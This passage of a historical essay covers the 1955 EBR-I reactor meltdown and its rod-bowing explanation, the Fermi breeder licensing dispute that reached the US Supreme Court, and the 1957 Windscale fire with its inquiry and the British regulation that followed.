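| 400 | 4 kW | 43 seconds | 1.2 mk |
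| 480 | 50 kW | 18 seconds | 1.9 mk |
| 490 | 106 kW | 10 seconds | 2.5 mk |
| 495 | 215 kW | 5 seconds | 3.2 mk |
| 499 | 1,000 kW | 0.9 seconds | 5.0 mk |

Argonne's engineers later calculated from the recorded power that the control rods had supplied 1.1 mk of reactivity. By 499 seconds the core itself had added nearly 4 mk, more than half of it in the last nine seconds.

The plan was to scram the reactor when it reached 1,500 kilowatts or when the power was doubling every second. The order to shut down came at about 499 seconds, when the power was already doubling every 0.6 seconds. The operator misunderstood it and used a slower method of shutdown than the scientist in charge had intended. Mazuzan and Walker write that he started to drop the control rods with a motor, while Touran believes that he slowly moved the reflector, the part of the blanket that returns escaping neutrons to the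 core. According to the engineers' reconstruction, the first command released the safety rods, which acted quickly but reduced reactivity by only about 1.2 mk. The power dipped briefly, then resumed its climb as the core regained the lost reactivity.

The scientist saw the mistake and hit the fast control, which dropped the outer blanket away from the core. This reduced reactivity by about 80 mk, many times more than the rods had. The blanket probably began to fall about a second and a half after the first command. By then the power was several times its normal level, and it peaked at an estimated 9,000 kilowatts. If the blanket had started to fall a twentieth of a second later, the peak would have been about 12,000 kilowatts by the same calculation.

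The excursion released about 14,000 kilowatt-seconds, as much energy as the reactor produced in 12 seconds of normal running. That was enough to melt fuel because almost no coolant was flowing and most of the heat stayed where it was produced. The reactor never became prompt critical. The engineers estimated its highest reactivity at 6.3 mk and its delayed neutron fraction at about 7.5 mk. This margin mattered more in EBR-I than it would have in NRX, because neutrons are so short-lived in a fast reactor. At 1 mk above prompt critical, the period would have been shorter than a millisecond, and the power would have risen too fast for an operator or the falling blanket to stop it.

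*Proving the Principle* records no sound, steam, smoke or explosion. The staff first learned of the damage when they restarted the coolant pumps and found the flow blocked and the coolant unusually radioactive. About 15 minutes after the excursion, radioactivity in the control room set off alarms, and everyone left the building. Gases from the fuel had leaked through a hole for the thermocouple wires. No one received a significant dose.

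Argonne removed the core in 1956 and shipped it to Illinois to take it apart. Kittel, Novick and Buchanan found in *The EBR-I Meltdown* (1957) that 40 to 50 percent of the core had melted, at temperatures between about 850 and 1,400 °C. Molten fuel had moved five inches up and three inches down among the blanket rods. The solidified metal was full of pores, which boiling coolant could have formed.

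The engineers concluded that the falling blanket, rather than the spreading of the fuel, had ended the excursion. The distinction mattered for larger breeders, because a reactor whose core shut itself down by coming apart, like a fuse, could not suffer a really bad excursion. The spreading could have shut the reactor down, since it left the fuel more than 40 mk below critical. To check, the engineers calculated what would have happened if the blanket had stayed in place. The fuel could spread only after it had melted and the boiling coolant had burst the fuel's steel jackets. By then the reactor would have released at least 25,000 kilowatt-seconds and heated the centre of the core beyond 2,000 °C. Kittel and colleagues found no sign of such temperatures, so the accident, which had been the best evidence for a natural fuse, no longer supported the idea.

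### Bowed rods

The usual explanation of the accident is that the fuel rods bowed inward. The chain reaction is strongest in the middle of a core, so the side of each rod that faces the middle gets hotter and expands more than the other side. This makes a rod with fixed ends bend towards the heat. The temperature difference is small when coolant flows normally, but it grew with the pumps off. The bowing packed the uranium more tightly, so fewer neutrons escaped and reactivity rose.

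Rod bowing explains why the core's power could rise on its own, but not why the core had often seemed stable. Argonne's *A Mechanism Explaining The Instability Of EBR-I, Mark III* (1961) adds a second, opposing effect. As the core warmed, heat also distorted a shield plate below it, which lowered reactivity. (Touran attributes the opposing effect to the plate above the core.) The plate took longer to warm than the rods did, so its effect could counteract theirs when power rose slowly but came too late when power rose quickly. A prompt increase in reactivity followed by a delayed decrease can also make power oscillate, as it had in EBR-I.

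On this account, the underlying fault was mechanical. Nothing held the rods apart in the middle, so each could bend without resistance from its neighbours. Argonne tested the idea by building a new core, installed in 1957, with zirconium spacers and other features to keep the fuel rigid. It reached full power with no sign of the old instability, and the AEC concluded that the problem was not inherent in fast reactors and that good engineering could remove it.

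This is good evidence for the diagnosis, though the comparison did not isolate the effect of bowing. Argonne's *EBR-I, Mark III-Design Report* lists better control of the coolant flow alongside the elimination of bowing. The old instability appeared only when coolant flow was low for the power, so better flow control might also have improved the core's behavior.

The last second of the excursion is less well understood. The recorder's pen ran off the chart for about two seconds, including the entire peak. The engineers had reduced the recorder's sensitivity tenfold several times as the power rose, and one more reduction would have kept the pen on the paper. The thermocouple on the other fast channel was not measuring the fuel, so the figures for the peak are extrapolations. Lellouche (1975) reanalysed the meltdown in *The EBR-I Incident* and got far better agreement with the data by assuming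 that the effect of the coolant had also become positive late in the transient. If Lellouche is right, bowing started the excursion, but the coolant contributed to it near the end. Tests on the rigid core could not settle this, because its engineers did not intend to let an excursion go that far again.

### A leak in April

Zinn reported the meltdown to the AEC the next day. According to *Proving the Principle*, AEC headquarters decided not to tell the public. The news leaked in April 1956, more than four months later, and the trade press and national newspapers covered it.

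The editor of the trade journal *Nucleonics* protested that the AEC had no authority to withhold information that did not affect national security, and that secrecy would undermine public confidence in the agency. It is hard to find a good reason for the AEC's silence. The accident had injured nobody, the reactor stood in a desert, and Zinn had warned of the risk beforehand. An early announcement would have caused some embarrassment, but so did the leak, which also gave people a reason to wonder what else the AEC had not disclosed.

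The experts who reviewed reactors were told about the excursion some weeks before the leak. On 20 March 1956, the Argonne physicist David Okrent described it to a subcommittee of the ACRS in Detroit. Officials of the company that wanted to build the breeder on Lake Erie were also in the room, but the people who lived near the site did not yet know about the accident.

### A breeder near Detroit

Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, had organized two groups to build the plant. Atomic Power Development Associates, a consortium of 42 companies, would do the research and design. The Power Reactor Development Company would own and operate the reactor, which it named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In August 1955 the AEC accepted the proposal into its programme of demonstration plants.

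The company planned to generate 100 megawatts of electricity from a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Sodium carries heat well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, but it burns in air and can explode in water. The designers therefore put a second sodium circuit between the reactor and the steam generators, so that a leak could not bring water into contact with radioactive sodium. A gastight steel building would enclose the reactor and its first circuit. The site, Lagoona Beach, was seven miles from Monroe, Michigan, a city of 20,000 people, and about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo.

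Fermi would be far larger than EBR-I, and there was no reactor of intermediate size. EBR-II, at 15 megawatts of electricity, would have been a natural step between them, but Argonne did not expect to run it until 1959, too late to serve as Fermi's prototype.

The ACRS had doubts about the Fermi reactor before the EBR-I meltdown. Its three-man subcommittee on fast reactors, chaired by the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, gave preliminary approval to the site in the spring of 1955 without asking for a prototype in a remote place. But in June the full committee warned that the company's safety assumptions rested on calculation, and that experiments had to confirm them before it could recommend operating such a reactor near so many people. EBR-I melted down five months later, and the accident turned this general concern about untested assumptions into a specific question about reactivity.

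The company, whose consultants included the physicist Hans Bethe, applied for a construction permit in January 1956. At the March meeting in Detroit, one of its physicists described three hypothetical accidents. In the first, the sodium boiled away and the blanket squeezed the core together, releasing energy equivalent to five tons of TNT. In the second, a substance containing hydrogen got into the core. In the third, some of the fuel melted, collected at the bottom of the reactor and formed a critical mass, and the rest of the core fell on top of it. He had not yet calculated the energy that the second and third would release, and the subcommittee agreed that nobody could judge the reactor properly without those figures.

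### The letter of 6 June 1956

The ACRS met on 3 June, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its advice to the AEC three days later. The committee knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But it found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run there without public hazard. It doubted that the company could get the information before its planned application for an operating licence, unless the AEC expanded its own research on fast reactors. Even then, the committee could not say whether the answers would arrive in time.

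McCullough wrote in the letter that the EBR-I accident was not directly relevant to Fermi, which had a different design. But nobody had yet clearly established what caused the positive coefficient, so nobody could rule it out in the new reactor. The committee wanted a clear demonstration that a coefficient of this size could not exist in Fermi. It recommended tests on a new EBR-I core built to prevent bowing, along with experiments on whether falling fuel could reassemble into a critical mass. It also wanted proof that the containment would survive a credible meltdown. If these studies were impossible or did not give enough assurance about the containment, it thought the AEC should turn EBR-II into a true prototype of Fermi.

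I think this reasoning would strike most readers as sensible.

The committee's letter did not settle whether to grant the permit, and its members interpreted the letter differently. Brooks told AEC officials that it was a compromise among members who disagreed about how likely the recommended experiments were to provide the assurance they wanted. He put his own confidence at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues as low as 50 percent. He believed the committee's duty was to take the most conservative position on possible hazards, and the commissioners' duty was to decide how much risk the project was worth.

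Brooks made a more general argument in a separate letter. He was fairly sure that experiments could answer the known questions about temperature coefficients and meltdowns, but the lack of a prototype bothered him because a new technology always brings "serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers". Many of these, he wrote, concern details that seem trivial. Engineers can test for a positive coefficient now that EBR-I has revealed one, but it is harder to design a test for a problem that nobody has thought of. If such problems first appeared in a prototype at a remote site, they could do little harm.

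### The permit and the withheld letter

The AEC's staff agreed with the ACRS that nobody could yet show the reactor to be safe at the site, that the research should go faster, and that the answers might come later than the company hoped. But the staff were more optimistic about the outcome. In July the company had promised to carry out many of the tests the committee wanted, and the staff believed the containment could hold the maximum credible accident. They recommended a permit, on condition that the company resolve the safety problems before it received an operating licence.

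The commissioners voted on the permit on 1 August 1956. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that they were doing something they "ordinarily would not do" before reasonable safety requirements were met. But he thought that waiting might delay an important programme and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. Commissioner Thomas Murray asked McCullough whether the ACRS had changed its views. McCullough said no, and Murray voted against the permit. The other three commissioners present voted for it, and the AEC issued it on 4 August.

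A week later, McCullough told his committee that the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it clearly meant to tie the project to its research on fast reactors. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution". In the letter, the committee had asked for experiments before operation but had not explicitly told the AEC to refuse construction.

The AEC's handling of the letter did more damage than its decision on the permit. On 28 June, while defending the pace of private development before a House subcommittee, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss mentioned that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there. The AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Murray, who wanted more money for research, read the conclusions of the ACRS letter to the same subcommittee. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about the letter. Anderson chaired the Joint Committee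 on Atomic Energy and was already feuding with Strauss.

Anderson asked for the letter. The AEC regarded it as internal advice on a pending case, and its staff feared that outsiders would misread it without knowing the discussions around it. In July the AEC sent him a copy and asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential", but the Joint Committee sent it back. The AEC also refused to give a copy to the governor of Michigan, whose constituents would live beside the reactor.

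The AEC's licensing chief, Harold Price, had given the letter to the company in mid-June. The company could therefore read the committee's doubts and amend its application to meet them, while the state of Michigan could not read them. When the commissioners learned this in October, they released the letter and admitted that their request for confidentiality had been a mistake. Confidential advice does have some merit, since experts may write more frankly if they do not expect publication.

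### The unions' challenge

On 31 August 1956 the auto workers', electrical workers' and paper workers' unions, which had many members around Detroit and Toledo, asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. No one had intervened in an AEC licensing case before.

The unions also wanted the government to build power reactors, while the Eisenhower administration preferred private companies. In July the House had narrowly defeated a bill for government reactors, and an election was approaching. Anderson suggested to Walter Reuther, the head of the auto workers' union, that the union intervene. An internal union memorandum described the permit as a chance to expose Strauss's willingness to relax safety requirements for the sake of private enterprise. In public, Reuther said that the reactor would have the unions' blessing if the facts showed it to be safe. The unions' political motives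 did not make their safety argument wrong, and their main evidence came from the AEC's own advisers.

The AEC granted a hearing but let construction continue. The hearing ran intermittently from January to August 1957 and produced nearly 4,000 pages of transcript. Price warned AEC consultants that voluntary testimony might violate conflict-of-interest laws, and no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions. During the hearing, the AEC also announced a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help and to waive its fuel charges for up to five years. The terms were standard and the negotiations had begun before the dispute, but the announcement was badly timed. Benjamin Sigal, the unions' lawyer, called the AEC's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia".

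The most useful technical exchange was about EBR-I. Bethe proposed to test Fermi for instability after it was built, by making its reactivity oscillate slightly at low power and measuring the response. He said that if the reactor were unstable at 300 megawatts of heat, warning signs would appear at 50 to 100 megawatts. Manson Benedict, a chemical engineer and one of the more cautious members of the ACRS, accepted that such tests could reveal the limits of stable operation. But he wanted the company to wait until Argonne had identified the cause of EBR-I's instability and shown that the method worked on fast reactors. Bethe agreed under cross-examination that someone had to find the cause first.

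Four other members of the ACRS testified that they stood by the letter of June 1956, but noted that research had advanced since then. The commissioners did not reach an initial decision until December 1958. It kept the permit in force and required the company to report on its safety research every three months. They confirmed the decision in May 1959. Of the commissioners who had voted in 1956, only Vance took part in these two decisions.

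### From the AEC to the Supreme Court

The legal dispute was over what the AEC had to find before allowing construction. Its own regulation required reasonable assurance that the company could build and operate the reactor at the site without undue risk to the public. The initial decision said that the reactor "will be able to be operated" safely, which Sigal argued was not the same thing. In the final decision the commissioners used the regulation's wording but added that their finding was "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". The unions thought this phrase revealed that the AEC had found enough assurance to let the company build, and was leaving the question of operation for later.

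The AEC replied that this was the point of having two steps. Congress knew in 1954 that reactor technology was still developing, and a company might solve problems during construction that it could not solve on paper. At the hearing the company had also waived any commitment to an operating licence, and it would lose its money if the tests went badly. The commissioners thought it "quite absurd" to suppose that such an investment would put pressure on them.

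In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled for the unions by two votes to one. The majority held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding for a construction permit as for an operating licence, and that it needed compelling reasons to allow a reactor near so many people. Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, thought that the AEC had to be free to proceed step by step where so much was uncertain. He refused to believe that the AEC would call a reactor safe in order to rescue the investors.

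The Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two in June 1961, in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the AEC had to make some finding about safe operation before construction, but could wait to make a definitive finding until it licensed operation. He wrote that problems that seemed insuperable now "may be solved tomorrow, perhaps in the very process of construction itself". He also noted that Congress had watched the AEC use this procedure for years without changing it. The majority rejected the appeals court's demand for compelling reasons.

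Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He wrote that once a company has spent millions on a finished reactor, momentum favours the company over the public. He called the AEC's approach light-hearted.

The Court decided only who would judge Fermi's safety, and when. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had acknowledged in a letter to Anderson that Congress had left disputed safety questions to the AEC and given the courts no power to second-guess it. The AEC could therefore make mistakes that nobody else could correct, he conceded, and a bad enough mistake might end in tragedy.

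### Who bore the risk of refusal

The AEC had a good argument for learning by building, but it did not show that the first large reactor had to stand 30 miles from Detroit. Bethe's tests needed a finished reactor, and analysis on paper could not replace them. If regulators demand conclusive evidence before anyone builds a new type of reactor, and the evidence can come only from building one, they will never approve a new type. A prototype in Idaho would have produced evidence too, but it would have cost more and taken longer, and the AEC wanted private companies to build plants where they could sell electricity.

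The AEC's answer to the critics' worry about money was less satisfactory. It said the company had knowingly accepted the risk of losing its investment in the plant, whose total cost the company estimated at $43 million. That may well have been true, but the AEC was also under pressure from its own commitments. It had promised research money to the project and chosen it to demonstrate that private enterprise could develop atomic power. Strauss had attended the groundbreaking and attributed opposition to an attack on free enterprise. Refusing a licence after construction would have been a defeat for the AEC as well as for the company.

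None of this proves that the AEC would have licensed an unsafe reactor. The AEC's optimism turned out to be justified on the question that EBR-I had raised. Argonne found a way to prevent bowing, and when engineers measured Fermi's power coefficient at low power in 1966, it was negative. Brooks was also right to worry about surprises, because some of Fermi's fuel melted later that year for a different reason.

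## The Windscale fire of 1957 and the British inspectorate

The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority ran two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the Cumberland coast of north-west England to make plutonium for British atomic bombs. On the afternoon of 10 October 1957, its staff looked into Pile No. 1 and found uranium glowing red. The damage came from a fire rather than an excursion of the kind that wrecked NRX and EBR-I, and the chain reaction had stopped two days earlier. The fire spread fission products over farmland and across Europe.

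### Cooling with air

The British first planned to cool their piles with water. Like NRX, a water-cooled graphite pile can gain reactivity when it loses its water. According to a magazine profile that a peer read out in Parliament (Hansard, 1958), Christopher Hinton, the engineer who built the piles, refused to take any conceivable risk with a water-cooled pile. This left only one site in Britain that seemed suitable, on a stretch of Highland coast that he could hardly bear to spoil.

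Each Windscale pile was a stack of about 2,000 tons of graphite with some 3,400 horizontal channels for fuel, which was uranium metal in sealed aluminium cans that the staff called cartridges. Fans cooled the pile by blowing air through the channels and up a 400-foot chimney. A loss of air hardly changed the reactivity, so the pile could not run away as a water-cooled one might if it lost its water. But the fans sent oxygen past hot uranium and graphite, both of which can burn, and the chimney released that air outdoors.

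The graphite had another drawback, which the designers did not fully understand when they began in 1947. Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal, and the displaced atoms hold extra energy, called Wigner energy after Eugene Wigner, the physicist who predicted the effect. When the graphite warms up, the atoms slip back and give off this energy as heat, which warms the graphite around them and releases more stored energy. Warming a gram of graphite by one degree takes roughly one joule, so a release of 200 joules per gram can raise the temperature by about 200 degrees if nothing carries the heat away.

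In 1952 the graphite heated up by itself while a pile was shut down. After that the staff deliberately released the energy stored in the graphite about once every nine months to a year. Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, described the procedure to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1957). The staff stopped the fans, ran the pile at low power until the graphite was warm enough, and then stopped the chain reaction. The release spread through the pile over several days. On several occasions some of the graphite kept its energy, and the staff restarted the chain reaction to heat it again.

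### The second heating

On Monday 7 October the staff turned off the main fans, and that evening they started the chain reaction. They stopped it early on Tuesday. Later that morning some temperatures were falling, and the staff concluded that the release was dying out before it had reached the whole pile. Shortly after eleven they began a second heating.

The official inquiry decided that the second heating was the primary cause of the accident. It judged that the heating came too soon, because much of the graphite was still warming up by itself, and was too rapid. The heating burst one or more cartridges. The exposed uranium oxidized slowly, producing more heat, until it and its surroundings caught fire.

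The staff had little chance of seeing this happen. They relied mainly on thermocouples, which engineers had placed where the pile was hottest in normal running. During a Wigner release, with the fans off, the hottest region was nearer the front of the pile, so the readings could look acceptable while some of the uranium overheated. The pile also had scanning gear to find burst cartridges by checking the air from the channels, but it needed a flow of air, and a Wigner release required the air to be nearly still. Viscount Stonehaven worked this out from the published account of the accident and raised it in the same debate, in a part printed separately in Hansard (1957). Mills confirmed this.

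On Wednesday 9 October one part of the graphite kept getting hotter. Late that evening, and several times during the night, the staff opened dampers to let air through. This cooled most of the pile but supplied oxygen to the burning uranium. Before dawn on Thursday an instrument in the chimney showed a rise in radioactivity that later grew much larger. By the afternoon the staff suspected a burst cartridge and turned on fans to use the scanning gear. The gear had worked when the engineers checked it before the release, but now it had jammed, which Mills blamed on the accident itself. At 16:30 the staff looked into the channels and saw red-hot cartridges.

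### Carbon dioxide, water and air

The fire eventually involved about 150 channels. Men in respirators tried to push the cartridges out, but many had swollen and stuck. The men were able to empty the channels around the fire to make a firebreak. In the early hours of Friday they piped in carbon dioxide from a supply meant for the new Calder Hall reactors next door, but it had no useful effect. Uranium can burn in carbon dioxide if it is hot enough, because it takes the oxygen out of the gas.

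The remaining option was water, which can react with very hot metal to produce hydrogen. The hydrogen might have exploded and thrown the contents of the pile into the air. Thomas Tuohy, the deputy general manager, took charge, as Lowry (2017) recounts from the inquiry's transcript and later interviews. Tuohy went up several times to look at the fire, trying to stand to one side to avoid the radiation coming straight from the core, and reported yellow and blue flames.

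The staff turned on the hoses shortly before nine on Friday morning. For more than an hour the water seemed to make little difference. Fans were still blowing air through the pile to keep conditions bearable for the men working at its face. When Tuohy had the fans turned off, soon after ten, the fire died down. This order of events suggests that cutting off the air mattered at least as much as the water, although Mills told the Lords that water had brought the fire under control. The water ran for thirty hours, and by the time the staff turned it off the pile was cold.

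The Authority made its first public statement at 13:00 on Friday, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1986). This was more than twenty hours after the staff had seen the red-hot cartridges. Early that morning they had warned the chief constable of Cumberland, who arranged for buses in case people had to leave. The managers judged from measurements by monitoring vans in the district that the public needed no special warning.

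### What escaped

The chimneys had filters only because John Cockcroft, the director of the research centre at Harwell, had insisted on them. Construction was already under way, so the builders put the filters at the top, and people called them "Cockcroft's follies", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust but let most of the iodine through as vapour. They reduced the harm, but it is difficult to know by how much. For example, little strontium escaped, but this was partly because strontium does not evaporate readily from burning uranium.

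The pile's instruments revealed little about the release, so scientists had to estimate it from measurements of air, grass and milk. Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, made new estimates using a new analysis of the weather. The table compares their estimates with the early official ones. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second, or 27 curies.

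| Material | Early official estimate | Garland and Wakeford | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 740 terabecquerels (20,000 curies) | 1,800 | 900–3,700 |
| Caesium-137 | 22 terabecquerels (600 curies) | 180 | 90–350 |
| Polonium-210 | none published | 42 | 14–110 |

Press reports in 2007 said the fire had released twice as much radioactive material as scientists had thought. The estimate for iodine had roughly doubled, but the estimate for caesium had grown eightfold. The fire also released polonium, which came from bismuth that the staff were irradiating in the pile to make triggers for bombs. *Measurements of the radioactivity of the cloud from the accident at Windscale* documents that Harwell found polonium on air filters from several parts of Europe. Official estimates of the harm nevertheless did not include it until the 1980s.

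The immediate danger was radioactive iodine in milk. Cows take in iodine from a large area of pasture and pass it into their milk, and small children who drink it get a high dose because their thyroids are small. Britain had no emergency limit for iodine in milk, so the Authority's health physicists worked one out during the weekend from the dose to a child's thyroid. American siting rules would later include a thyroid limit too. On the night of 12 October the Authority stopped deliveries from farms within about two miles, between 12 and 17 depending on the account. Within days the ban covered some 200 square miles. The farmers poured the milk away, and the Authority paid about £60,000 for it.

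The last restrictions on milk ended on 23 November. By then, six weeks of decay alone had reduced the iodine-131 to about a fortieth of its original level. The farmers could have turned the milk into butter or cheese and stored it until the iodine had decayed. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, citing the fire's official history, says officials considered this but rejected it for public relations reasons.

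### Estimating the cancers

A committee of the Medical Research Council, a government research body, reported in November 1957 that it was "in the highest degree unlikely" that the fire had harmed anyone's health. The usual estimate today is that the fire caused about 190 cancers, roughly 100 of them fatal. *Radiological Consequences of the 1957 Windscale Fire*, an information sheet from the National Radiological Protection Board, explains part of the change. The board raised its early-1980s estimates at the end of the decade, when international bodies concluded that radiation was more dangerous than they had thought.

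The main calculation is simple. Scientists add up the doses to everyone exposed, which gives a total of about 2,000 person-sieverts for Windscale, and multiply by the risk of fatal cancer, about 5 percent per sievert:

2,000 × 0.05 = 100 deaths

This estimate assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at very small doses. Most of the people in the total received very little, so if tiny doses are harmless, the true number could be far lower. The estimate also used the older release figures. With Garland and Wakeford's figures, it grows by several dozen cases, according to Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007).

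Nobody can check the total by counting, because a hundred deaths over several decades would disappear among the millions of cancer deaths from other causes. Thyroid cancer in Cumbria offers a better test, since it is rare and the local children received the highest thyroid doses. McNally, Wakeford and James studied it in 2016, in work that Devanney summarizes. People in Cumbria who were under 20 at the time of the fire had slightly more thyroid cancer than people of the same age elsewhere in England. But people born in Cumbria between 1959 and 1963, after the iodine had gone, had almost the same excess. None of the differences was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for clustering of cases. This makes a large local effect unlikely, but such a study could easily miss a small one.

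The 1957 committee was probably right that no individual had received a dose likely to cause illness. But a small risk spread over millions of people can still cause deaths, and the committee's statement did not cover that possibility.

### The Penney inquiry

On 15 October the Authority appointed a committee of inquiry under William Penney, who had led the development of the British atomic bomb. The other members were Basil Schonland, the deputy director of Harwell, and two professors of engineering, J. M. Kay and J. Diamond, who advised the Authority. The Authority's secretary also served as the committee's secretary. The committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits. It finished its report on 26 October. The *Journal of Radiological Protection* reprinted the report as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October*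 (2017).

Several MPs doubted such a committee was independent enough. In an exchange recorded in Hansard (1957), George Brown asked for a second inquiry under a scientist less closely involved in the Authority's work. Frank Anderson, a local MP, said people in West Cumberland had no confidence in the committee. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, replied that he could think of nobody else with Penney's knowledge who was not directly concerned with this part of the work. The next month he told the Commons that all the real experts were, in one way or another, "employed under the Atomic Energy Authority". Canada had faced the same difficulty after the NRX accident.

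Penney's committee named the second heating as the primary cause of the fire, but it also criticized the Authority. It found that the pile's instruments were inadequate for a Wigner release. The operators had no manual for the procedure, only brief written instructions, and responsibilities within the organization were unclear. The committee thought the staff had dealt with the fire promptly and well once they found it.

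It was less certain about what had burned first. A burst uranium cartridge seemed the most likely source, but the pile also held cartridges of lithium and magnesium, from which the Authority made tritium for hydrogen bombs, and one of these might have failed instead. The University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*, an exercise based on the 234-page transcript of evidence, still asks students to weigh the competing explanations.

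### What the public could read

Macmillan presented a White Paper, a government report to Parliament, on 8 November. He told MPs that it contained a "less technical version" of Penney's account, which the committee itself had prepared. It also included the findings on health and a memorandum from the Authority. Penney's full report stayed secret until January 1988. When an MP asked for it in 1986, the minister referred him to the White Paper and a 1958 technical report.

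The White Paper gave Penney's main finding, that the second heating came too soon and too fast. Its most contentious sentence came from the Authority's memorandum. The Authority blamed inadequate instruments and "faults of judgment by the operating staff", and attributed these faults to weaknesses of organization. Macmillan repeated the sentence in his introduction. Lord Lawson, a former miner, told the Lords that it was upsetting the workers at Windscale.

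The operators had misjudged the state of the pile, but second heatings were an established practice, and the thermocouples were in the wrong places for this one. Better-informed operators might have waited, and better-placed thermocouples would have given them a reason to. The last few words of the Authority's sentence allowed for this, but they were easy to overlook. Readers without the full report could not see how the Authority had reached its conclusion or compare it with the evidence of the 37 witnesses.

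Production pressure also received little attention. The military programme required more plutonium than the piles had been built to supply, and by 1957 it required tritium as well. To meet these demands, the staff had changed what they loaded into the pile and let more Wigner energy build up between releases. Mills assured the Lords that no military or civil experiment had caused the accident. This was probably true, but people were asking about more than experiments, and routine production for weapons had made the pile harder to run safely.

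Macmillan withheld the report on the grounds that the Authority had commissioned it to help manage its own plant, that it dealt with a defence installation, and that only a specialist could follow it. The defence concern was a good reason to remove some passages, since the government had not revealed how it made tritium and polonium. The government could also have argued that witnesses speak more frankly in private. None of these reasons required it to keep missing instructions or unclear responsibilities secret.

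Other reasons for withholding the report emerged later. According to *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a news broadcast catalogued by Learning on Screen, the files showed that Macmillan had ordered a rewritten version after warnings that the original would damage confidence in the nuclear industry. In his diary he worried about the effect on the US Congress, which was about to consider sharing nuclear secrets with Britain again. That was a serious diplomatic interest, but the report stayed closed for another 29 years after Congress changed the law in the summer of 1958.

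The Authority was much more open about the contamination. Dunster, Howells and Templeton (1958), in *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident, October 1957*, presented their measurements to an international conference in Geneva less than a year after the fire. Foreign experts could therefore learn much about iodine in Cumberland milk, but not what Penney had found about the people and organization running the pile.

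### "No bearing"

Britain was building its first commercial nuclear stations when the pile burned. On 8 November, Macmillan assured the Commons that the accident had "no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations" (Hansard, 1957). Alfred Robens, a Labour MP, had a commercial reason to welcome this assurance, since Britain hoped to export such stations.

An annex to the White Paper gave the technical argument. The new reactors followed the design of Calder Hall, in which carbon dioxide circulates in a closed loop. If a cartridge burst, its fission products would enter the loop, and only a small amount could leak out. The operators could use the main fans to cool the reactor without feeding a fire. The graphite also ran hotter than at Windscale, so many displaced atoms returned to their places during normal running and less Wigner energy built up.

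This was a largely sound answer to whether the same fire could happen again. In 1967 some fuel melted in a single channel at Chapelcross, a Scottish plant of the Calder Hall type, without anything like the Windscale release. But supporters of the design sometimes claimed too much. Six weeks after carbon dioxide had failed to put out the Windscale fire, Stonehaven told the Lords that the gas was a fire extinguisher. As a coolant, it was safer than air because it made a fire much harder to start.

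Macmillan's wider claim that the pile, a military installation, had "no connection whatever" with the civil stations was wrong. The Authority was advising the owners of all those stations on safety. If it was poorly organized and had given its own operators poor instructions, that mattered to anyone who depended on its advice. Any large reactor near farms also needed a plan to deal with contaminated milk.

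Macmillan's ministers also saw lessons in the fire for the power stations. Mills promised that these lessons would be "carefully applied". A year later Lord Merrivale told the Lords that they had greatly helped the designers of the four stations then under construction, at Bradwell, Berkeley, Hunterston and Hinkley Point. But the government did not change its siting policy. Mills said the fire gave no reason to make it more restrictive, because it already kept the first stations out of heavily built-up areas.

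### Fleck's three committees

Macmillan asked Alexander Fleck, the chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries, to lead three further committees. One examined the Authority's organization, another its health and safety arrangements, and the third the technical evidence about the piles and Wigner energy. The first two had reported by January 1958.

In July 1958 a minister told the Commons that the Authority was strengthening its safety branch, as Fleck had recommended (Hansard, 1958). The Authority also set up committees to plan for emergencies with local organizations, beginning at Windscale. Until then its staff had improvised. One peer complained that cattle from the area had gone to market in Carlisle and on to Devon before anyone thought to check their milk.

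Fleck's technical committee finished in July 1958. It recommended that the Authority install better instruments, carry out another Wigner release in Pile No. 2, and then return the pile to normal operation with some changes in procedure. The Authority decided against this and never restarted either pile.

### The Act of 1959

On 10 February 1958, four months after the fire, the government announced a system of licensing and inspection for reactors that did not belong to the Authority. Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act in July 1959. Everyone except the Authority and government departments now needed a licence to build or run a reactor on a site. The Minister of Power, or the Secretary of State in Scotland, could attach safety conditions to licences, covering everything from design to maintenance, and appoint inspectors to enforce them. These inspectors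 became the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate.

The Act also made licence-holders pay for any radiation damage, whether or not they had been negligent. They had to hold insurance or other cover for £5 million, and Parliament would decide what to do about larger claims. Mills thought the sum ample because claims from Windscale had totalled less than £100,000. Critics objected that one accident was a poor guide to the cost of another, and that cancers might take decades to appear. The original bill allowed ten years for claims, but by February 1959 the government had extended this to thirty.

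The government's case for the Act depended mostly on facts other than the fire, although the timing suggests that the fire caused it. Electricity boards were building large reactors, and a private company had just started a research reactor at Aldermaston. Reginald Maudling, who introduced the bill in the Commons, did not mention Windscale in his opening speech (Hansard, 1959). He argued that the existing law was inadequate on safety and uncertain about who would pay for an accident. The government could already license reactors under an Act of 1946, and the opposition asked why it needed another power. Maudling answered that the old power could not give regular assurance that owners were building and running reactors to the highest standards.

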